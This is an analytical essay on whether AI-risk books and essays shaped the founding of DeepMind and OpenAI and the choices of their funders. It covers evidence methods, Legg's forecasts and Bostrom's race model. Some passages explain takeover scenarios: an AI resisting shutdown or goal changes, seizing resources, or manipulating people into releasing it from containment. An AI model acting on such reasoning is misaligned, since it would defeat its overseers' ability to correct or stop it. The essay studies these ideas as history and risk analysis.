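# How AI-risk books and essays influenced AI company founders and policymakers

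## What counts as evidence that a text changed a decision

Since about 2000, a fairly small group of philosophers, computer scientists and essayists has published warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, or even wipe out humanity. Some of their readers went on to found AI companies, fund them or write government policy on them. A quotation and evidence that someone read a book before starting a laboratory are not enough to show that the book led to the decision, though in a given case it may well have.

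OpenAI's founding shows how hard it is to tell whether a text changed a decision. In 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In May of that year he approached Elon Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to court documents that Reuters described in The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. The two men announced OpenAI in December. This sequence suggests that the book led to the company, but Musk cited a quarrel with Google's co-founder when he testified in 2026 about how OpenAI began. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama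 over AI's biggest breakup* quotes him as saying, "The reason that OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a speciesist".

### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions vary, and the popular blog Wait But Why (2015) used a stricter one, requiring AI to be at least as capable as a human "across the board" rather than just in most work. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In many of the warnings, superintelligence follows soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research could improve other AI systems. Such rapid growth in capability is called an *intelligence explosion*.

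An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Altman explained the difficulty using the "fitness function", the quantity a program optimizes. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often optimize it in ways their makers did not predict. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on rivals to spend less on safety because each fears the other will finish first. A reader who fears a race may stay out of it or enter it to win, so the same book can precede opposite decisions.

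### The chain of influence

A text influences the world in four steps: someone reads it, changes a belief, makes a decision as a result, and the decision has an effect. Any of these steps can fail. Some people cite books they never finished. The investor Ian Hogarth wrote in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* that he finished the book on a plane to the United States, which is good evidence that he read it but no evidence that it changed a decision. Other readers believe a book but don't act differently. Others have already decided and cite the book afterwards, because fear for humanity is a better public reason than wanting to beat Google.

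It is hard to establish even that a text changed a reader's beliefs. Altman praised Bostrom's book but did not write that it had changed his mind, and in the same post he traced some of his views to the Stanford lab and to his undergraduate adviser.

Economists have tested whether research changes officials' beliefs and decisions in a setting far from AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated what an early-childhood programme would achieve, and many of them then saw the result of a real trial. On average they moved their estimates towards the finding, though about a quarter did not change theirs. In the second, the researchers started with 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited a random subset to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters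 for taxpayers. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Some 15 to 24 months later, attendance had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent them.

If the mayors who attended otherwise resembled the control group, those last two figures mean that about 42 in every 100 of them sent letters, and 32 of those 42 would have done so without the session. So the research caused only about one in four of the adoptions among mayors who heard it. This share does not carry over directly to AI founders. Very few people start AI laboratories unprompted, which should raise the share of those decisions that a text explains. But people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read a book about it, which makes the book look more influential than it was.

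The best experiment on AI policy measured whether texts engaged legislative offices, but not whether they changed decisions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some messages told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the control messages only described the organization behind the email. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information by 28%. A vivid text, such as the scenarios common in AI-risk writing, can therefore win a legislator's attention at least as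 well as a fact sheet can.

### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Nobody will run a randomized trial on the founders of AI companies, so the evidence has to come from documents and memories.

**Contemporaneous records** come first. These are emails, diaries, posts and minutes that people wrote while they were deciding, before they knew how the story would end. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out thousands of pages of them, including the 2017 diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A memoir would be unlikely to include that line. But people also write emails to persuade, and a founder asking for money from a billionaire who fears AI has good reason to write about that fear. In litigation, lawyers also pick the pages that help their side. Dates matter too. An archived copy of Altman's post has no date, so placing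 it in 2015, before OpenAI existed, requires a repost on the forum LessWrong, *Linkpost Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*.

Public statements from the time are less candid than private ones. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Musk and Altman's interview at OpenAI's launch, in which Musk explained that "we want AI to be widespread". The interview records the reason the founders chose to give the press at the time.

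The next kind of evidence is **textual borrowing**. If a bill or national strategy repeats a distinctive phrase, definition or number from an essay, someone on the drafting staff had almost certainly seen the essay or a summary of it. But drafters can borrow words without anyone changing a decision. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of US federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at getting their concerns into official discourse, and that the government then added those concerns to a traditional innovation agenda. The dissertation *Setting the Agenda for AI* describes the official attention to ethics as partly superficial.

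**Retrospective testimony** is what participants say later about why they acted. It is the most plentiful evidence on this subject and probably the most overrated. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategy, then asked them two years later what that strategy had been. In 58% of cases the two accounts disagreed. Golden suggested faulty memory, or a wish to make past behaviour look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and were less pessimistic, arguing that such reports are usable if the researcher's measure is reliable enough. Their point is fair, but it offers limited reassurance about founders' testimony, because a motive from ten years ago is harder to report accurately than a firm's strategy from two years ago, and podcast remarks aren't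 collected with a validated questionnaire.

Founders also have an interest in making their companies' origins sound noble. On the stand, Musk repeatedly called OpenAI a charity. The Indian Express points out in *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* that the word does not appear in the 2015 launch post, yet his lawsuit rested on the idea that OpenAI was one. (Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected the suit in May 2026.) Authors have reasons to claim credit too, since influence sells books and attracts donors. Critics who blame the warnings for an AI race may also exaggerate the warnings' influence, because their argument depends on it. Testimony is stronger evidence when the speaker has a reason not to give it, as when a founder admits that a writer he now dislikes influenced him.

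**Third-party accounts** by reporters and biographers can draw on interviews with people who disagree with each other. But these accounts usually depend on what the participants say, and five articles may all repeat the same anecdote from one founder.

**Timing alone** is the weakest kind of evidence. It can rule out a text that appeared after the decision, but it does little to show that an earlier text influenced it. Progress in AI research gives authors a reason to write about AI and investors a reason to fund it in the same year, even if neither group influences the other.

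### Process tracing

Social scientists test causal claims about single cases with a method called process tracing. The researcher sets out rival explanations of an event, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the resulting tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim, sufficient, both or neither. The examples in the last column of this table apply his scheme to the claim that a book led a founder to start a company.

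| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The founder praised the book in public |
| Hoop | Still in the running | Eliminated | The founder met the book's argument before deciding |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | Minutes show the founder dropping another plan and giving the book as the reason |
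| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rival explanations eliminated | Eliminated | Seldom a single document; usually several tests together |

The same clue can belong in different rows, depending on how unusual it is. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer, Straker, dies with an odd surgical knife on him. If such knives are extraordinarily rare, the knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to harm the horse. If they are only a little unusual, the knife is a straw in the wind. Similarly, praise for a book is stronger evidence from someone who otherwise never recommends books than from someone who recommends one every week.

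Holmes gets his answer mostly by elimination. Hoop tests clear the human suspects, which leaves the horse, and the positive evidence against the horse is modest. For an AI company, the other explanations include money, rivalry with Google and the scientific appeal of the problem. But rival explanations do not always exclude one another, as Collier noted in a 2019 addendum, citing the political scientist Sherry Zaks. Bostrom's book and Musk's quarrel with Page could both have mattered, and Musk might have shrugged off the quarrel if he had never read or heard an argument about extinction.

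### A worked example

The political scientist Andrew Bennett noted in the Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the standard mathematics for revising a probability given evidence.

A founder reads a warning about AI and a year later starts a company to build AI safely. Before opening the archive, a historian puts the odds that the text was *needed* for the decision at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. (The Brazilian figures, 10 mayors against 32, come to about the same.) She then finds an email from the week of the decision in which the founder urges the text on a colleague. She judges such an email four times likelier if the text was needed than if it was not, say 40% against 10%. The rule is to multiply the prior odds by that ratio, which statisticians call the Bayes factor:

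(1/3) × 4 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. In a hypothetical group of 200 such founders, 50 needed the text, and 20 of those wrote the email. Of the 150 who didn't need the text, 15 wrote the email. So 20 of the 35 emails, or 4/7, came from founders who needed the text.

One fairly good document has therefore raised the historian's estimate from "probably not" to slightly better than even. A second, independent document of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 3, or about 84%, but another email in which the founder repeats the first would add almost nothing.

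The arithmetic is correct, but the "four times" is a judgment, and the result depends heavily on it. At one and a half times, the same email gives a probability of only 33%. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives a more extreme example. An imaginary researcher has twelve observations, nine for her theory and three against. She treats each ordinary observation as five times more likely under the theory it favours, and a secret memo, one of the nine, as fifty times more likely under hers. Together these give a Bayes factor of 156,250. A colleague who uses one and a half for the ordinary observations and two for the memo gets about 15 from the same evidence. Zaks warned in 2021 that researchers can become overconfident in this way when they rely on their own sense of how strong the evidence is.

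López and colleagues propose counting only which side each observation favours and computing a range. For nine observations favouring one theory and three favouring its rival, their formulas give roughly 2.7 to 21, depending on how generously one treats the rival theory. That is an improvement on 156,250, but the method treats the observations as independent, so a founder who tells the same story in six interviews could be counted as six observations instead of one.

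### Strong, moderate and weak

For cases with few documents and much repetition, three words are more honest than a decimal.

Evidence is *strong* when a record from the time links the text to the decision, in the words of the person who decided or someone present, and the main rival explanation cannot account for the decision by itself. It is *moderate* when the person can be shown to have encountered the text before deciding and something besides timing connects the two, such as borrowed wording or matching testimony from people with different interests, but a rival explanation is still plausible. It is *weak* when the claim rests on timing, a participant's later statement, or a third-party account with no traceable source.

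A grade has to apply to a particular link and a particular decision. A book might have had no influence on whether a company was founded but a large influence on whether it began as a nonprofit. Altman's post alone is strong or at least moderate evidence that he read Bostrom, though people sometimes recommend books they have only half read. It is weak evidence that Bostrom influenced the decision to found OpenAI.

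## Singularity writing and the founding of DeepMind, 2000–2014

DeepMind, the London company that now leads Google's AI research, is an early example of people setting out to build superintelligence after hearing warnings about it. Demis Hassabis, a former games designer, founded it in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and the computer scientist Shane Legg. They met their main early investor through a conference organized by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to make sure that superhuman AI would be friendly to people. Records from the time suggest that DeepMind grew more out of enthusiasm for AI than fear of it, though fear did play a real part.

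### From hope to warning

The *singularity* is a hypothetical point when AI becomes smarter than people and begins to improve itself, so that nobody can foresee what follows. Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* (2009) attributes the name to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had black holes in mind because an outside observer cannot see past the edge of one.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil presented the best-known optimistic version of the idea. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he argued that computing power was growing exponentially, that machines would therefore reach human intelligence within a few decades, and that people would gradually merge with them.

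In essays from the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as anyone could build it, because he assumed that a mind so much smarter than ours would also see more clearly what was right. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring one about. Over the next few years he gave up that assumption and came to think that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. The stock example is a program that runs a paperclip factory. If it became superhumanly capable and kept its original goal, it would have a reason to turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence, but now he wanted someone to work out how to make it "friendly" before anyone built one carelessly.

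The warning developed within a movement that looked forward to superintelligence, and both views were presented at the Institute's annual Singularity Summit. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 meeting in New York, at $498 for a weekend ticket. Anna Salamon of the Institute said in the opening talk that a smarter intelligence might get rid of us because our matter was not arranged in the best way for its goals. She also compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested growing a self-improving AI inside a sealed computing environment and releasing it only if it proved benign. Kurzweil, the optimist, replied that the seal would fail because people would have to look inside to check, and the AI could then manipulate them into releasing it. Ronald Bailey, who covered the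 summit for Reason, wondered why everyone was so excited given such dangers.

A listener could leave such a meeting convinced that superhuman AI was possible and would matter more than anything else, but not that it was likely to be fatal. At least one of DeepMind's funders seems to have reached roughly this view.

### Shane Legg

Legg is the founder with the clearest ties to the movement. He is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to university in 2003 for a doctorate under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

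Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his thesis, studied a mathematical model of a perfect learner. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff had worked out an ideal way to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, which considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In the late 1990s Hutter added a theory of decisions, so that the learner acts on its surroundings as well as predicting them. He called the result AIXI and proved that it comes to behave optimally wherever a general-purpose agent can. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but Legg used the theory to define a measure of how intelligent any agent is:

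Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment it might face. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much, so an agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, especially simple ones. The formula puts no condition on what the rewards are for. A machine could therefore outscore any human on Legg's measure and still do terrible things, a point Yudkowsky later made.

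Legg raised the question of danger in the last section of the main text, which is about three pages long and titled "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" In the preface, he described the closing discussion as his own and previously unpublished. His acknowledgements thank Hutter, other colleagues and his mother, but do not mention Yudkowsky or the Institute. This is only weak evidence that they did not influence him, since people often leave influences out of acknowledgements.

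Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize when he finished his doctorate, according to *Machine super intelligence*, The Lecture List's notice for a free public talk he gave in London on 31 October 2009. The prize shows that people in the movement knew his work before DeepMind existed, though it came after the thesis and so cannot explain why he wrote it. The UK Transhumanist Association organized the talk, and the last item on the programme was again whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. By then Legg had a research post at University College London, where he met Hassabis.

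This is strong evidence that Legg had thought about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, but the evidence that any warning made him want to found a company is weak. He had spent years on the theory of superintelligent machines because the problem interested him, and it probably would have kept interesting him without Yudkowsky's writing.

### Hassabis's own ambitions

Hassabis wanted to build AI before most of these texts could have given him the idea. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, traces the ambition to games. Hassabis took up chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age. Watching himself improve, he wondered whether a computer could also learn through experience. He later programmed the hit game *Theme Park*. In the summer of 1997, a few months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion,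 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

Hassabis's next steps fit that plan. He started a games studio, Elixir, in 1998 and put much of its effort into a political simulation that proved too ambitious. After closing the studio in 2005, he began a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before attempting AGI. Charles Matthews, his mentor in Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis "had a plan" and already believed at 20 that certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted.

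Singularity writing could have given Hassabis his ambition only if the writing came first, a requirement known in process tracing as a hoop test. The Go conversation took place two years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and three years before the Singularity Institute was founded, so the claim fails for Kurzweil's book and for everything the Institute published. Matthews was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and stories about founders tend to grow neater with age, but Hassabis's neuroscience doctorate is a matter of record and supports the account.

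Risk writing may have had more effect on how Hassabis thought AI should be built. The main inside account is *The Infinity Machine*, a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on critics and rivals, including the estranged Suleyman, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page for *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The book is therefore better evidence than a single founder's testimony, though much of it is still people explaining themselves years later. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the assumption that a singleton, one project that develops AI first and faces no serious rival, gave the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded centre to work on safe superintelligence together.

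Hassabis could have picked up this idea from Legg, his link to Yudkowsky's circle. But Mallaby also connects it to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who leads a team of young strategists and saves the world. Hassabis first read the novel around the time of his doctorate, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, another review of the biography. Nobody, probably not even Hassabis, can now tell how much of the idea came from the novel and how much from the institute's essays.

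### The Summit and Peter Thiel's money

In August 2010, after spending a year trying to get an invitation, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on how neuroscience could guide the building of AGI. Hodson called the lecture an alibi for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and venture capitalist who funded the conference. Legg spoke on measuring intelligence, and Yudkowsky was also on the programme, according to MIRI's list, *Singularity Summit*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organized the summit under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute.) DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

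Accounts differ on how DeepMind's founders reached Thiel. In the Millicosm review's summary of Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel. Sam Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. Hodson left Yudkowsky out and described Hassabis pursuing Thiel on his own initiative. The two versions give Yudkowsky different amounts of credit, but they are compatible, since Hassabis could have decided to approach Thiel and then needed an introduction. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get access to Thiel, so he would probably have found someone to introduce him even without Yudkowsky.

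At the previous Summit, Thiel listed seven scenarios and asked the audience to raise their hands for the one that worried them most. Bailey, whose seven estimates add up to 110%, estimated that about 5% chose robots killing everyone and 30% chose the last option, that the singularity would take too long to happen. A liveblogger for The New Atlantis estimated roughly 10% and 30%, and noted laughter and applause for the last option. Thiel then said that he, too, worried most about delay.

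His reasons were economic. He said that American real wages had been flat since 1973, although people had once expected to become rich and idle. Lenders count on growth when they make loans, so he attributed the 2008 financial crisis to technology's failure to deliver growth that people had already borrowed against. Without faster progress, he said, Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and retire at 80. The liveblogger compared this reasoning to a poker player's claim that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already decided how to use the winnings.

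Thiel may still have cared about safety. He had given the Institute more than $100,000 by then, and he wanted a "good singularity" quickly. On a panel with Yudkowsky at the same Summit, he said that once he found out about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world" (The New Atlantis, 2009). Perhaps he thought that the Institute would make the singularity good and investors would make it fast. But according to the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone whose main aim was to keep AI in careful hands would have had little reason to mind DeepMind becoming mainstream.

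There is moderate evidence that the singularity movement brought Thiel to DeepMind. He knew its ideas, paid for its conference, the Singularity Summit, and met the founders there. The evidence that he invested to make AI safer is weak. Few investors in 2010 would have backed a company whose stated goal was AGI, and without the Summit Hassabis might have started DeepMind later or on a smaller scale. Bringing Thiel together with two of the founders may have been the most useful thing the risk writers did for the company.

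### Legg's answers in 2011

DeepMind was already running when Legg answered a questionnaire on AI risk that an interviewer was emailing to experts. His replies are unusually good evidence because he gave them years before AI safety became something a company could advertise.

Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, Legg put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In a post on the last day of 2011, he gave similar dates and noted that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he took the question to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was much less likely, because he expected a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us to do so efficiently.

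Shane Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He was less sure of an intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky's circle tended to be. He expected the human team that understood the first human-level system to scale it up before it began to improve itself. That self-improvement might be very fast, or it might achieve little because of steeply diminishing returns.

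The questionnaire asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to create AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. People did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be shaky until they had something concrete to study. One reader objected that a researcher can understand a design, and check that it is safe, without trying to build it. That is a fair reply if theory can get that far on its own, which Legg doubted. Someone who shares his position can accept most of the warning about AI and still conclude that researchers should try to build AGI rather than wait. His answer is probably the closest thing to a written safety rationale for DeepMind from its first year.

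Legg was also asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was near, and he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and carry what it had learned from one to another. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had taught itself the Atari game *Breakout*. The program met the first half of Legg's condition in a small way but did not meet the second. Hodson reported that moving the on-screen paddle even slightly higher would have made it fail.

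In 2011 Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, thought there was too little awareness of AI risk, but he called greater awareness a double-edged sword. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race, so warning people about dangerous AI might bring it about sooner.

### Tallinn and Musk

Other wealthy technologists were hearing or repeating the warning by then. At a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the audience he was concerned that an AI superior to humans would wipe us out. He had no doubt that people would soon create AI, and he wished more of them would think about the risk. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans? (2011)*, a post on the physics blog Backreaction, describes the talk. The blogger, who was in the audience, found Tallinn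 likeable but was not persuaded. She thought AI was much further off than he did, and that a truly intelligent species would not destroy life without a reason. The post is good evidence of what worried Tallinn in 2011, but it does not establish which texts had prompted the worry or whether it decided where he put his money.

Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023), an article from Time magazine. In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk acquired a small stake in DeepMind.

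Musk may have invested in DeepMind to keep watch on a dangerous technology, but he may also have simply liked ambitious companies. The canteen story comes from Hassabis himself and was published 11 years later. Both points weaken the evidence that the warning led Musk to invest. If the story is accurate, though, Musk heard about superintelligence two years before Bostrom's book came out, from someone who was trying to build it.

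### The sale to Google

Musk then boasted about DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and both reviews of Mallaby suggest that this helped bring Google in as a buyer. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis also rejected a bid from Musk, who Mallaby says wanted to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". According to the LessWrong review, Google's main attraction was that it could credibly promise enough computing power.

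Zuckerberg, at least, seems to have bid for DeepMind without thinking AI was especially important, so the bidding does not look much like the secret panic Legg had feared.

At the founders' request, DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Hodson. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if any was ever developed. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

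A clause about who controls AGI is hard to explain without some belief in AGI and some worry about it, and Legg had expressed both in writing. But the clause also let the founders keep power after selling, which most founders would like, and Hodson stressed how much Hassabis wanted independence. The LessWrong review also describes Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on pressing Google for an ethics and safety board, while the Millicosm review says he never believed in superintelligence the way Legg did. So the strongest push for oversight may have come from the founder whom singularity writing had influenced least. The evidence that risk writing shaped the terms of the sale is moderate at best.

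DeepMind's bargaining power depended on its finances, and accounts of those differ. Hodson reported that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. According to reviewers, Mallaby's account is that Thiel had stopped investing and Hassabis was spending half his time raising money, which he hated. Mallaby's account fits better with what happened to the safeguards.

Hassabis invited Musk to join the oversight board, which was meant to keep AGI in one careful project. He did so partly to avoid hard feelings over the failed bid. The board met at SpaceX, with Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman present. After hearing DeepMind's plans, both men backed a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis saw this as a betrayal.

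DeepMind tried outside oversight again on a smaller scale. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division that needed access to patients' records, and he appointed an Independent Review Panel of respected figures from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that he left because he worried the panel was more for show than for real oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

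In 2019, Hodson's source still maintained that the Ethics Board gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. By 2026, according to the Millicosm review, no oversight committee remained and Google had completely absorbed DeepMind. The founders' worries about AGI had led to a signed contract with Google, but the contract did not keep the company independent.

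## Bostrom's Superintelligence and its first powerful readers, 2014–2016

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Brundage (2015) pointed out in an academic journal review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, that earlier writing on the subject had mostly been conference papers, edited volumes and journalism. Within a year Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recommended the book, Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research, and the research group Open Philanthropy was telling donors to take the danger seriously. Most of these readers had encountered the argument before, so it is hard to separate the book's influence from what they already believed.

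### The argument of the book

Bostrom thought AI the likeliest route to superintelligence because people can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory, none of which they can easily do to a brain. He then asked how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might go far beyond it. He described the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human developers supply the effort. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as fast. Bostrom considered a fast or medium "takeoff" more likely than a slow one.

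A project that went through a fast takeoff first could get so far ahead that nobody could stop its AI from pursuing whatever goals it had. Bostrom called this a *decisive strategic advantage*. The future would then depend on those goals, and Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that intelligence does not guarantee good ones, an idea Bostrom called the *orthogonality thesis*.

A harmless-sounding goal doesn't make an AI safe either, because some intermediate aims help with almost any goal, an idea called the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More hardware would let it calculate more digits, so it also has a reason to acquire resources without limit. This could bring it into conflict with people, who might interfere with it and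 who need the same resources to live.

Bostrom also used the example of a paperclip factory. Its AI could understand that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips but would have no reason to care.

People would therefore have to solve the control problem before building the system, since afterwards it would resist correction. Bostrom went through the obvious solutions, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found most of them more dangerous than they looked. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

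Bostrom's argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff but, as he said, does not require superintelligence to be near. Brundage collected the best objections to a fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so it can't be improved all in one place, and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stop machines at a limit that human intelligence also faces. If any of them is right, AI could still have bad goals, but people would have more time to notice and fix them.

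### The race model

Someone who accepts this argument still has to decide whether to build AI, and rivals complicate the decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published the year before the book, sets out a small mathematical model of the problem.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

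A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. The added risk matters to that team only when it wins, which is half the time, so it offsets 0.5 points of the gain. The team is therefore better off cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

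As both teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At a safety level of 0.75, the extra 0.67 points from winning are worth only 0.5 points, which equals the loss from cutting further, so neither team gains by doing so. The probability of disaster is then 25%, and both teams would have been better off staying at complete safety. The general formula for the safety level in this case is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams.

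The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More rivals raise the risk in these examples because a team's own cuts to safety can hurt it only if it wins. Each of five equal teams wins a fifth of the time, compared with half the time when there are two, so each has less reason to be careful. Enmity raises the risk because teams that mind losing to a rival have more reason to gamble on safety.

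Less obviously, information about capability makes teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about whoever is just behind. At enmity 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have to pick one safety level for every situation, and they pick a more careful one.

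However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take that risk. The percentages are not forecasts, since µ = 1.5 is only an illustrative value. At µ = 2, the 25% in the first row falls to zero.

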